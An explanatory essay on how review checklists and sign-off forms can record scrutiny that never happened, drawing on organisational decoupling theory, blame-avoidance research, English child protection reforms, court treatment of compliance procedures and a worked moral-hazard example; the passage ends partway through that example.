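# Review checklists as defensive documentation: when sign-off forms record scrutiny that did not happen

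## What review forms are and how they come apart from the work

A review form is a checklist or template that a reviewer completes to record that somebody checked a document or decision before it went out. Most end in a sign-off, the signature or click by which a named person (the signer) approves the document or attests to the check. The form is meant to record scrutiny, the work of comparing content with evidence, but a reviewer can complete it without doing that work. This matters more now that people sign documents drafted by AI systems, because the review may be the signer's only contact with the text.

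Jeffrey Stephan signed about 8,000 foreclosure documents a month for GMAC Mortgage, a large American company that collected payments on home loans. A 40-hour week would have left him little more than a minute for each. He swore in affidavits for the courts that he had personal knowledge of the loan files, but later testified that he did not read the affidavits before signing them, according to Levy's dissent in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, a case in Maine's highest court.

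### Three jobs of a checklist

A checklist can prompt an action, pass information between people, or leave a record. An airliner's cockpit checklist does all three to some degree. For their NASA report *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) watched 42 airline crews over 72 flights and interviewed pilots from seven carriers. They set out eight objectives for the checklist used on a normal flight. Several concern prompting, such as helping pilots recall how to configure the aircraft and giving them a standard to fall back on when tired. Others concern communication, so that crew members check one another, stay informed of the aircraft's state, and know which duties are theirs. The last objective is quality control, which gives airline managers and government regulators some control over how pilots prepare the plane.

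Most airlines at the time used a paper checklist card that left almost no record of its use. Degani and Wiener consider the card's main defect to be that it doesn't show which items the crew has completed. The card would look the same whether the crew had set the flaps or forgotten them. But forgetting the flaps soon affects how the aircraft flies. Two airliners crashed in the late 1980s after taking off without their flaps extended, and in both cases US investigators named misuse of the checklist among the probable causes.

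A review form for a document always leaves a record, since the record is what the reviewer hands in. It may also prompt someone to open a source, or show the next reader which passage the reviewer found doubtful, depending on how people write and use it. A wrong figure in a document doesn't cause an immediate, visible failure, as a missed step before take-off can, so it may go unnoticed for years.

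People can even fill in the record without doing the check at all. Fortune (2024) reported that several people at Boeing's South Carolina plant had recorded a required test at the wing-to-body join on 787 aircraft as complete without performing it. Boeing said its engineers saw no immediate threat to flight safety, and the US aviation regulator opened an investigation.

### Why organisations keep procedures they do not follow

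The best-known explanation of how a procedure survives in this condition comes from organisational sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so many formal procedures if these do not run the work. Researchers who observed organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspection so vague that it coordinated very little. These findings were hard to reconcile with the prevailing theory that organisations have rules, job titles and procedures because these coordinate the work.

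Meyer and Rowan's explanation is that customers, funders, courts and regulators share beliefs about what a properly run organisation has: a safety department, a personnel office, accounts in a certain form. The paper calls these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without asking what the procedures do for results, though the beliefs may be true. An organisation that adopts the expected procedures gains legitimacy, and with it money, support and some protection from awkward questions. Without them it looks negligent, however good its work. For example, a building needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. The economic analyses that managers commission to win over investors are more like review forms, though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". Ceremonial compliance means adopting a procedure because outsiders expect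 it, whatever it does for the work.

A ceremonial procedure interferes with daily work because it takes time without helping to get the work done. It is also too general. A review form written for every document an agency issues will contain boxes that make no sense for a particular document, and the reviewer still has to meet the same deadline. Different outsiders may also want incompatible things, such as a faster answer and a longer review.

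Meyer and Rowan describe four ways an organisation can respond when a required procedure does not fit its work, and each has a drawback. It can refuse the procedure and lose the support that came with it. It can follow the procedure to the letter and cut itself off from outside demands, until people inside and outside it see that it cannot manage its affairs. It can admit openly that the procedure does not fit, which destroys the legitimacy the procedure was there to provide. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that its present arrangements are no good.

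On this account, organisations instead keep both the procedure and the work but separate them, which the paper calls decoupling. They keep the official procedure in the form that outsiders recognise, while people do the work as they judge best. The separation lasts because managers avoid close inspection, which would only produce a public record of the mismatch, and because everybody assumes good faith. Staff trust that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials and categories at face value, since that is more stable and certain than inspecting the work. Similarly, a manager who receives a signed review form files it without asking what the reviewer did, because the question would sound like an accusation.

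The theory applies less strongly where buyers can easily judge the product. There, an organization's survival tends to depend on its efficiency, and its procedures stay close to the work. Schools, research units and government offices produce things that are harder to appraise, so they rely more on people's confidence in them. Meyer and Rowan remark that customers and governments can inspect each car and discredit a bad one in law, which is much harder to do with a high school graduate. Most reviewed documents are also hard to appraise. A reader cannot tell from a finished report whether anybody compared its figures with their sources, which is a large part of why readers want a form.

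The 1977 paper makes six propositions and suggests ways to test them, but it has no data of its own. Later research supports at least its claim about adoption. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites a series of studies in which organisations adopted procedures for legitimacy, and adds interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco. Of these charities, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The documents they called strategic plans varied remarkably. Some leaders believed fervently in planning, while other charities struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. Because the study relies largely on what leaders told interviewers, it is better evidence about why charities adopted plans than about how the plans affected daily work.

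### Why this needs no dishonesty

A review form can stop matching the work without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence on which such organisations depend is "in no way fraudulent". People who believe in their organisation tend to make things work informally, often against the rules. If a reviewer skips half the boxes but spends the afternoon on the telephone with the author about the one paragraph that worried her, the form is a poor record of scrutiny that did take place.

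The gap between the form and the work can also arise without anyone planning it. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emergent, meaning it grew out of many separate responses without anyone designing it. For example, one office might add a form and another inherit it, then staff leave and the caseload doubles. After a few years, the people who sign the form may never have met anyone who did the check as intended.

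This charitable reading does not extend to the GMAC affidavits. An affidavit is a sworn statement, and Stephan swore to personal knowledge that he did not have. Levy called the dishonesty "severe" and wanted the trial court to hold a hearing on whether it amounted to contempt. Legal Newsline's *Maine SC refuses to sanction GMAC in foreclosure case* reported that the majority did not hold GMAC in contempt, but let stand a decision that penalised Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that had brought the foreclosure, for submitting an affidavit in bad faith. Decoupling may help to explain how a company comes to see thousands of false statements as ordinary paperwork.

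### Two ways for an error to pass a signed form

Researchers long used "decoupling" only for cases where an organisation has a rule but does not follow it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling and distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, where the organisation follows the rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose.

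An invented example shows the difference. A charity that advises local councils on flooding is about to send out a briefing, which says that a new barrier would protect 14,000 homes. The engineering study behind the briefing gives the number as 1,400. The charity's review form has four boxes and a line for a signature:

- Every figure in the text has a citation.
- Every citation leads to a published source.
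- Names, dates and headings follow the house style.
- The summary agrees with the body of the text.

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organisation has a rule but does not follow it. For example, a charity requires somebody to review each briefing, but the reviewer ticks the form's four boxes and signs it without opening the briefing.

Under means-ends decoupling, the reviewer spends her whole afternoon on the briefing. She follows every citation, has a dead link and two misspelt names corrected, and ticks all four boxes truthfully. The figure of 14,000 has a citation that leads to the engineering study, and the summary agrees with the body because both have the wrong number. The briefing goes out with the error because none of the boxes requires anyone to compare a number in the text with the number in the source.

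The two completed forms are identical, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the file. The evidence has to come from the work itself. At Boeing, it came from a worker who saw something irregular in the test and told a manager while the records listed the test as complete. For documents, a computer log of whether the reviewer opened the briefing would help a little, but a reviewer can leave a file open for two hours while doing something else.

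Planting errors is a better test. The charity could plant some errors that the checklist covers, such as dead citations, and some that it doesn't, such as figures that differ from their source. A reviewer who repeatedly signs off on briefings with dead citations is not doing the check. If a reviewer catches the dead citations but misses the wrong figures, they are doing the check faithfully and the form is at fault. The test needs several briefings because a careful reviewer can miss one dead citation.

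In real cases, one signature can involve both faults. Cox (2010), *Foreclosed Justice*, is testimony to Congress by the homeowners' lawyer who questioned Stephan under oath. By Stephan's account, his only check was to compare the figures in an affidavit with a computer screen, but he did not know how the figures got into the system or how anyone kept them accurate. So he left most of what he swore to unchecked, which is policy-practice decoupling, and the check he did make could not have shown that a borrower owed the money. Cox also reports that after a Florida court penalised GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006, the company's legal staff filed a directive meant to correct the practice, but the practice continued. Cox was GMAC's opponent and wrote as one, though Levy also notes that the Florida court had already penalised the company for the same conduct.

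The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Closer supervision may cure empty ticking, but it would not have helped with the flood briefing, where the reviewer was already following the form exactly. Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two, as demands for accountability push organisations to bring their practice into line with their policies. This is a judgement based on a review of existing research, not a count of cases, and it could be wrong for any particular industry. Among the consequences they list are increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals to monitoring. The charity could easily go this way if somebody adds a fifth box after the barrier error and a sixth after the next, until filling in the form takes up the time the reviewer used to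 spend reading. Whether added rules ever pull practice back into line is a question for research on recoupling, the process by which a formal rule comes to govern daily work after a period when it did not.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*, question whether "decoupling" should mean more than the "classic" gap between policy and practice. Bromley and colleagues defend the broader meaning by pointing out that the 1977 paper already mentioned decisions which people implement with uncertain consequences. For anyone designing a review form, knowing which of the two faults the form has matters more than the label.

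### Defensive documentation

Suppose the council relies on the briefing and the error comes out a year later. The charity's director takes the signed form from the file to show that somebody checked. Meyer and Rowan noted that economic analyses can serve this purpose by supplying "rational accountings after failures occur", which let managers whose plans have failed show investors and superiors that they followed prudent procedures. Defensive documentation means records that people make or keep mainly to protect themselves or their organisation if something goes wrong. It overlaps with ceremonial compliance, but it is useful after a failure, whereas ceremonial compliance wins approval while things are going well.

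The definition includes the word "mainly" because a record can protect its maker and also improve the work. The cockpit checklist helps regulators hold pilots accountable, and it also reminds the pilot about the flaps. The charity could add a space on its form for the reviewer to write the source page for each figure. To fill that in honestly, she would have to open the engineering study at the right page, where she would very probably see 1,400. The page numbers would also be the charity's best evidence of diligence if the council ever sued. By contrast, a line reading "I have reviewed this document with due care" takes a second to sign and changes nothing in the briefing.

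A form can be both defensive and useful, so the better question is how much of the reviewer's time goes to lines that could change the document before it goes out, and how much to lines that will matter only if someone later complains. A rough test is to ask of each line whether the organisation would keep it if no outsider could ever see the form. The charity would have good reason to keep the page numbers but little apparent reason to keep the declaration of due care.

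## How a completed form protects an organisation and its signers

A line such as "I have reviewed this document with due care" stays on a form because somebody expects to need it after a failure, when a regulator, a journalist or a court asks who checked the document and how. Organisations also add many forms after failures, because a new form is among the easiest ways to show that they have responded.

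### Why failures produce forms

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of risk. His lecture to chartered accountants, *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), starts with auditors. The primary risk in an audit is that a company's accounts are materially misstated, which would hurt the people who rely on them. But auditors had also come to think about the secondary risk of losing money and reputation themselves if the accounts proved wrong.

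To reduce the primary risk, an auditor might go to a warehouse and count the stock. To reduce the secondary risk, she writes up her file so that a later reader can see she followed the firm's method. The same work often reduces both risks. Society relies on professions, insurers and governments to handle risks on other people's behalf, but Power argues that they increasingly concentrate on protecting themselves from blame.

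After a failure, an organisation has even more reason to rely on documentation. The underlying problem may be hard to solve or even understand, but the organisation can always extend its reporting and controls, and outsiders can see that it has done so. Power describes this as an institutionalised way of responding to crisis. His classic example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. It requires directors to evaluate their company's controls over financial reporting, and auditors to give an opinion on whether those controls work. In Britain, the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, became a question about how the country registered and monitored doctors.

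Controls of this kind have to be auditable, meaning that an outsider can inspect them without having watched the work, so they come with what Power calls "auditable trails of documentation". Auditors have preferred to give opinions on managers' processes because effectiveness is hard to define and they worry about liability if they vouch for it. For the charity that sent out the flood briefing, a signed form for every briefing is auditable, but an afternoon that a reviewer spends with the engineering study is auditable only if she writes something down about it. As the recorded steps multiply, staff begin to worry about being caught without a record as well as about making an error.

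Power thinks it "completely rational" for individual teachers, accountants, lawyers and doctors to invest in avoiding blame, and irrational for any one of them to stop alone. They need not be cynical to act this way. Power's example is student references, which he says have become blander and less informative over the years. A referee who writes candidly takes a small personal risk and gains nothing. Once most referees avoid that risk, employers learn little from references and pay consultants for the information that references used to contain.

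Power's evidence is fairly thin. He read through twenty years of two accountancy magazines, and he calls his observations impressionistic. He also raises the objection that, for a company whose main asset is its reputation, the secondary risk may be the primary one. He answers that the distinction still matters for individuals inside the company, who see blame as a serious harm. This seems right for review forms, since a reviewer may lose her job over a wrong figure in a briefing, while the charity loses some credibility.

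He doubts, however, that the threat of lawsuits is the main cause. He argues that changing liability law would reduce defensive habits only slightly, because they are now part of how people and organisations operate. If so, a charity that nobody could sue would probably still want its signed forms. Power (2009) later argued in *The risk management of nothing* that company-wide risk management systems provide security that is limited at best and illusory at worst.

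The political scientist Christopher Hood examines the same behaviour from the perspective of officials who fear blame. In *The Blame Game*, he describes three ways they avoid it. They can argue about what happened, using excuses and spin. They can shift responsibility, for instance by delegating a risky task to an agency or a contractor. Or they can work in ways that leave as little as possible to criticise, such as following a set procedure. An official who uses her own judgment is responsible for a bad result, but if she applies the standard procedure, critics have to attack the procedure, which usually has many authors and may predate everyone in the office.

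Procedures are especially attractive to people who are criticised both for taking risks and for avoiding them. The paper *Business Risk Management in Government* notes that inquiries often find officials taking risks without enough thought or planning, yet critics berate public servants almost as often for being too cautious. Becoming more or less cautious would satisfy only one group of critics, but a completed form gives an official some answer to both, because she can say that she considered the risk and reached her decision in the approved way.

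### Rules after inquiries: child protection in England

This process took place over several decades in child protection in England. In June 2010 the education secretary asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to find out why earlier reforms had disappointed. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) describes a "defensive system" that emphasised procedures and recording so heavily that social workers' expertise suffered. The review's first report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, Part One (2010), links the main inquiries to the reforms that resulted from them.

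| Inquiry | What followed |
|---|---|
| Maria Colwell (1974) | Area Review Committees |
| Cleveland (1988) | Early versions of the national guidance *Working Together*, and serious case reviews |
| Victoria Climbié (2003) | Policy proposals that led to statutory Local Safeguarding Children Boards |
| Peter Connelly (died 2007) | A government-commissioned progress report by Lord Laming (2009) |

In *What do Serious Case Reviews achieve?*, Sidebotham calls the inquiry into the death of seven-year-old Maria Colwell a critical episode because it led agencies to formalise their procedures for working together. The Cleveland inquiry examined how professionals had handled a large number of suspected cases of child sexual abuse in 1987, and it strongly criticised their treatment of the children. The two inquiries dealt with different kinds of failure, but both added to the same body of guidance.

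The first government guidance, in 1974, was seven pages long. By 2010, according to research by Nigel Parton that Munro cites, it had grown to 390 pages and referred readers to ten supplementary documents with another 424 pages. Staff also had local rules to follow. The Climbié inquiry found 13 documents of policies, procedures and guidance on children's services, so a shortage of written instructions was unlikely to be the problem there.

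Rules accumulated partly through serious case reviews, which local boards hold when a child dies or is seriously injured and abuse or neglect may have played a part. Over two decades, these reviews repeated the same messages. According to Munro, even reviews that attributed errors to gaps in knowledge and skill tended to recommend more compliance with a growing number of procedures. This is understandable, because a board can issue a new procedure within weeks and show that it has done so, whereas improving the judgment of hundreds of social workers takes years and produces no document to present as evidence.

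The deadlines for assessing children show how a reasonable rule could go wrong. Cases had been drifting while children might have been in danger, so the government set timescales for assessments. It then made the timescales a performance indicator, and inspectors looked at the indicator. Managers and staff became preoccupied with finishing assessments on time, at the expense of doing them well. Munro explains the fault using a thermostat, which corrects any difference between the room's temperature and the dial setting but cannot detect whether the setting is sensible. A manager who checks only that staff completed the initial assessment form within ten days is doing the same. She would also need to ask whether ten days was the right measure of success for that child.

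Munro's explanation involves what Power calls secondary risk, although she does not rely on his term. She writes that for some professionals, following the rules can seem less risky than taking personal responsibility for a judgment. Social workers could expect censure both for removing a child from a safe home and for leaving one in a dangerous home. Her final report adds that cautious practice usually moves the risk to someone else, as when a teacher or police officer refers a doubtful case to a social worker.

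Referrals to children's social care rose by 11 percent, from 547,000 children in 2008/09 to 607,000 in 2009/10. In each year, only six percent of those children went on to have, or continued to have, a child protection plan. Munro attributes the excess referrals partly to fear of missing a case. The figures support this explanation better for the high number of referrals than for the rise. If people had made the extra 60,000 referrals purely to protect themselves, the share of children with plans should have fallen slightly, but it stayed at about six percent. The published percentages are whole numbers, though, and could hide a small fall.

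The government largely accepted this history. In the foreword to the government's formal response, the Department for Education's *A child-centred system* (2011), the minister wrote that individual tragedies had prompted reviews and inquiries, which led to new legislation, longer rulebooks and more procedures.

### The case that forms encode lessons

A less suspicious explanation for all these rules is that people use written procedures to pass on what they learned from a failure to colleagues who were not there. The cockpit checklist includes the flaps because pilots do forget to set them. On this view, a form that gets longer after each inquiry records what the organisation has learned, and its usefulness in court is a by-product.

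Munro gives this explanation a good deal of support. She insists that child protection had no golden age and that all the reforms responded to serious defects in practice. She also says that procedures let people from different agencies predict what each will do, which matters when a police officer, a doctor and a social worker meet for the first time over one family. Procedures spread the methods of experienced staff and give novices somewhere to start. Experienced workers can use them as a checklist when reviewing their own work, particularly after an interruption. Moreover, the national guidance grew mainly because its writers kept adding advice on good practice, which is closer to teaching than to self-protection.

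How an organisation treats the form over time should show which explanation is right. The wording won't, because the same form can serve both purposes. An organisation that is learning would add items that match the cause of the failure, check whether the error became rarer afterwards, and remove items that made no difference. One that is mainly protecting itself would add whatever it can show to outsiders and seldom delete anything, because whoever deletes a box will have to explain why if the error it was meant to catch recurs.

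English child protection looks defensive on the first and last of these points. The case reviews found weaknesses in skill but prescribed procedures, and the guidance grew to more than fifty times its original length. It is harder to tell whether errors became rarer, because boards review only the cases that end badly. Munro treats the reviews' repeated messages as a sign that the system learned poorly, but the reviews might have described the same mistakes even if procedures had prevented half of the deaths.

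A fairer test is to remove a rule in some places and see what happens. By the time of Munro's final report, the government had exempted four local authorities, Cumbria, Knowsley, Hackney and Westminster, from parts of the statutory guidance. They most often asked to be exempted from the assessment deadlines. Munro reports that staff in Westminster and Knowsley could now use their judgment to balance speed with accuracy. This is encouraging about working conditions, but settling the question would require comparing outcomes for children there with outcomes for similar children elsewhere.

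A form can remind a social worker to speak to a child alone, but it does little to make the child trust her. Munro cites research by Elaine Farmer and colleagues that suggests why rules alone were not enough. When children in care were returned to their birth families, success rates ranged from 10 to 64 percent between social work teams, and depended mainly on the team's skill and investment.

The most plausible reading is that both explanations are true, but at different stages. People added most of the rules for good reasons, then kept them because removing them was risky for whoever would have to sign the decision. Munro's recommendations fit this reading. She wanted to remove most of the prescription but keep common rules for joint work, and she even proposed some new duties.

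### What courts make of formal procedures

A lawsuit tests this protection more strictly than general criticism does, because the opponent has every reason to show that the procedure was only a formality. The best evidence on how well procedures protect organisations in court comes from American employment law, where employers accused of discrimination often cite their grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies.

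*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues, analyses how judges treated these structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to the structures over that period, and eventually inferred from their mere presence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman's explanation is legal endogeneity, in which the organisations that a law regulates help to shape its meaning. Employers adopt a grievance procedure, for example, as a sign of compliance. People within organisations come to believe that having the procedure amounts to compliance, and eventually judges do too.

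Judges were most likely to defer when the employees bringing the case lacked clout, or when the legal theory required a ruling on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives. Whether a reviewer really compared a briefing with its source is also very hard to observe afterwards. If judges treat review forms as they treated anti-harassment policies, a signed form should carry most weight when the scrutiny it records is hardest for outsiders to see. This extrapolates from the finding, since the sample did not cover disputes over who checked a document.

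In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of formal structures. They studied a representative sample of judicial opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, using logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of an outcome.

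The structures did not necessarily win the cases. Judges write their opinions after deciding who should win, and a judge who already thinks the employee's evidence is weak may cite the anti-harassment policy as a further reason. Some employers with good procedures may also have discriminated less. Both studies rely on written opinions, and most disputes end without one. The studies do show that, over several decades, federal judges often accepted the existence of a procedure without asking whether it worked. That makes a procedure worth having for a defendant, whether or not it helps staff.

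The finding carries over to documents only in part. A judge cannot look up an employer's motive, but anyone can compare the flood briefing with the engineering study, so no review form could persuade a court that the briefing was right. The form can only help show that the charity took reasonable care, so its value depends on whether care is at issue, as it usually is in a negligence claim. If the charity had promised in a contract that its figures were accurate, the council could show that the promise was broken without discussing the review.

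### Maine's attempt to make compliance a defence

Judges in the employment cases gave weight to procedures although no statute required it. In the 1990s Maine tried writing that kind of protection into law for doctors. Under a demonstration project, doctors in certain specialties could volunteer to work to written practice guidelines. A participating doctor who was sued could plead as a defence that she had followed the relevant guideline, but the patient could not introduce the guideline to prove that she had departed from it. Supporters hoped that participating doctors would order fewer tests and procedures whose only purpose was to guard against lawsuits.

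Many doctors joined, but defendants hardly ever used the defence in court, so the project offers almost no evidence on whether such a defence would win cases or change how doctors practise. It does suggest that professionals will readily sign up for legal protection even if few of them ever use it. A doctor lost little by enrolling, since the guideline could only help her.

Maine's one-sided design let doctors use a guideline in their defence but stopped patients from using it against them. Without that restriction, a patient's lawyer could have pointed to a step that the doctor missed. Maine's legislators evidently thought that doctors would not accept that risk along with the protection. Organisations that write review forms do not normally get one-sided protection. If a form says that every figure will be compared with its source, an opponent can hold the organisation to that standard.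 Courts commonly treat an organisation's own rules as relevant evidence of what careful work would have involved, although breaking such a rule does not by itself prove negligence.

### How prosecutors test a paper programme

The US Justice Department instructs prosecutors to be more sceptical than the judges in the employment cases were. A company under criminal investigation can ask for credit for its compliance programme, meaning the policies, training and checks it uses to try to stop employees breaking the law. A good programme can affect whether prosecutors bring charges and what penalty they seek. In its guidance on evaluating these programmes, the department directs prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority to function, and works in practice. It warns them against crediting a "paper program", one that exists in documents and does little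 else.

Someone putting the same questions to the flood charity would need more than the signed form. They would ask who chose the four boxes and why none of them concerned the accuracy of figures, how many briefings each reviewer handled in a week, and whether a reviewer could hold one back against the director's wishes. Above all, they would ask for examples of briefings that reviewers had sent back. A charity that had signed off 300 briefings and returned none would have trouble arguing that its review worked in practice.

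Prosecutors can be more demanding partly because they can require a company to produce internal messages and can interview the people who filled in the forms. A judge in a civil case mostly relies on the evidence the two sides present, and an employee with little money may not be able to gather much. This fits the finding that deference was greatest when plaintiffs lacked clout. A form that protects an organisation well against a plaintiff with little money may therefore offer little protection against a determined investigator.

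A company that knows prosecutors will ask whether its checks work has a reason to test them and an equally strong reason to write reports stating that it did. Similarly, Power predicted that the auditors' opinions required by Sarbanes-Oxley would default to a standard form with defensive, uninformative wording. The department's questions are still better than asking whether a procedure exists, because a false account of testing is harder to sustain once investigators talk to staff.

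### When the record turns against the signer

A completed form is a statement about what somebody did. If that statement is false, the signer can be worse off than if she had never filled in the form.

Suppose the charity's form now has a fifth box that says "I have compared every figure with its source." The reviewer is in a hurry and ticks it without comparing any of them. She has been careless, and because of the form she has also told her employer something she knew was untrue. English courts have long followed the rule in *Derry v Peek*, a House of Lords case, that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knew it was false, did not believe it, or was reckless about whether it was true. If the charity sends the form to the council as an assurance and the council loses money by relying on it, the council may have a claim for deceit as well as negligence. In the United States,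 a knowingly and wilfully false statement to a federal agency on a material matter can be a crime even if it was not made under oath.

A dishonest signer also loses protection that a careless one would keep. Professional regulators generally treat dishonesty as more serious than carelessness, and professional insurance commonly excludes dishonest acts. The penalty in the Maine foreclosure case was also for bad faith.

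A truthful form can also harm the organisation. Suppose the reviewer does open the engineering study and writes in the comments, "Source seems to give 1,400, check with author." The author is on leave and the council is waiting, so she signs anyway. The charity can no longer claim that nobody noticed the error, because her dated note shows that she noticed it before the briefing went out. The note would have been good evidence of diligence if someone had acted on it.

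Organisations that understand this may prefer their reviewers to write less. Power warned that the pressure to show compliance would push people's real opinions "underground", or leave them visible only in coded form among disclaimers. A reviewer might, for example, telephone the author about a doubtful figure and leave the comment box empty. The scrutiny is real, and the author may well correct the briefing, but the form gives the next reader no record of it. One principle that Munro adapted from the police for child protection is that recording a decision is itself a risk decision, which staff should make by weighing how likely and how serious the harm would be. This is sensible advice for social workers, but people who would rather not leave a record can also use it as an excuse.

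### When a form helps, does nothing or harms

A form helps its signer most when the dispute is about whether she took care and the form records specific work she did at the time. Page numbers beside each figure record that work far better than a tick. Such a record also protects her against hindsight, because after a disaster the warning signs look obvious and people forget how the evidence looked beforehand. Under two more of the police principles in Munro, a risky decision should be judged by its quality rather than its outcome, and compared with what similar professionals would have decided in the same circumstances. Both require some record of what the signer knew, so defensive documentation of this kind is legitimate protection that a careful reviewer deserves.

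The form gives no protection when the dispute is about something other than the review, such as whether the figures are right when a contract promised they would be. It gives little protection when the signer has attested only to something vague. "Reviewed with due care" may satisfy a funder who files the form unread, but a lawyer will ask what the care consisted of, and the signer will have to answer from memory. The form harms the signer when it shows that she claimed a check she did not make, or that she knew of a problem and signed anyway.

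A completed form doesn't always protect both the organisation and the signer. Power describes internal control systems as also allocating responsibility, and a review form does this by recording the reviewer's name. If the reviewer ticked the boxes without opening the briefing, the charity can produce its procedure and say that she broke it. This defence weakens if the charity gave her forty briefings a day, or if it had already received a warning, as GMAC had from the Florida court.

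If she followed the form faithfully and its four boxes didn't cover the error, she can show that she did everything the charity asked of her. The charity then has to explain why it never asked anyone to compare the figures with their source.

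## How that protection changes the reviewer's effort

If a signed form reduces the blame a reviewer would face for an error, it also gives her less reason to look for errors. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people insured against a loss take less care to avoid it. The idea comes from the fire and marine insurance trades, and Kenneth Arrow applied it to health insurance in 1963.

### Compliance as insurance

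*Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) extends the argument to companies that buy compliance programmes. American companies had historically been strictly liable for their employees' wrongdoing, but *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes how several areas of law had begun to reduce liability for companies with compliance programmes. Federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which took effect in 1991, also favoured companies with such programmes.

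According to Laufer, a company buys compliance mainly so that prosecutors will treat an employee's crime as that person's act and not the company's. It therefore spends only as much as it needs to shift the liability. Once it has that protection, it has less reason to prevent crimes, and senior managers can keep pressing staff for results while "winking" at how they get them.

Laufer admits that compliance does not meet the legal definition of insurance. He also says the moral hazard would disappear if programmes changed how companies behave. He doubts that they do, and he thinks prosecutors and courts have no objective way to tell an effective programme from a cosmetic one. If they could tell the difference, a company would have to buy an effective programme to get the protection.

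His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites a survey covering 1,694 large and medium-sized American firms, in which 27 percent of respondents said their organisation knowingly broke the law at least sometimes. This suggests that misconduct can continue alongside ethics codes, but not that the codes made anyone less careful. His classification of companies is also hard to reconcile with his claim that some compliance efforts increase misconduct. Among companies whose managers tolerate lawbreaking, he expects the most misconduct where spending on compliance is low, and only moderate misconduct where it is high.

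His argument applies to review forms only with some care, because he writes about firms, which protect themselves partly at their employees' expense. If the flood charity can use a signed form to blame the reviewer, she has more reason to check the briefing, but the charity has less reason to give her an afternoon to do it. If the form protects the reviewer herself, she may put less effort into checking.

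### Effort moves to what managers can measure

A form can also change what a reviewer works on, even if she works as hard as before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides her attention among several tasks. With two tasks, her wage is

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

where x₁ and x₂ are measurements of her performance on each task, α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which her employer rewards them, and β is a fixed salary. Each measurement reflects her effort plus some random error. She chooses how to spend her time by weighing the expected wage against the personal cost of the effort. The risk of unlucky measurements is the same however she divides her time, so it affects the rates her employer sets but not her choice.

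In the main version of the model, that cost depends only on her total effort, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. She therefore spends the hour on the task that earns more. Suppose x₁ is the number of completed review forms and x₂ is the quality of her scrutiny. A manager can count forms but can hardly observe scrutiny, so α₂ is close to zero. Any reward for completed forms then draws her attention away from scrutiny.

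Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer may do best to set α₁ to zero too and pay a fixed salary, even when it can measure the first task well. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. The paper's main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

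This explains how a reviewer can be busy all day and still miss the wrong figure in the flood briefing. If the charity praises her for clearing forms quickly, or for never leaving a box blank, she will get good at those things. Punishing her harder for errors would help with moral hazard, but would do little here if nobody could trace errors to her.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how strongly protection can affect effort. Its numbers are invented, and no organisation supplied them.

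Suppose that 10 percent of the charity's draft briefings contain a serious error. A reviewer can skim a draft in 0.1 hours (six minutes) and catch 10 percent of the errors, or spend 3 hours on a full check and catch 70 percent. An error she misses can bring blame, awkward meetings and harm to her career. On average, counting errors that nobody ever notices, this is as bad for her as 60 extra hours of work. She picks the option with the lower expected total of review time and harm, both measured in hours.

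| Arrangement | Skim (hours) | Full check (hours) | Her choice | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No form | 5.5 | 4.8 | Full check | 3% |
| Form that halves the blame | 3.0 | 4.1 | Skim | 9% |
| Same form, with 3% of forms inspected | 4.2 | 4.1 | Full check | 3% |
| No form, but a second reviewer | 2.8 | 3.9 | Skim | 4.5% |

Without a form, a reviewer who skims lets errors through in 9 percent of drafts, for an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.09 × 60 = 5.5 hours per draft. The full check lets errors through in 3 percent, for an expected loss of 3 + 0.03 × 60 = 4.8 hours, so the reviewer does it out of self-interest.

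Now the charity introduces a form that takes 0.2 hours to fill in and halves the blame for an error to 30 hours. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.09 × 30 = 3.0 hours if she skims and 3 + 0.2 + 0.03 × 30 = 4.1 hours if she does the full check. She therefore skims, and three times as many errors reach the council. Her expected loss has fallen from 4.8 hours to 3.0, so she may sincerely regard the form as an improvement.

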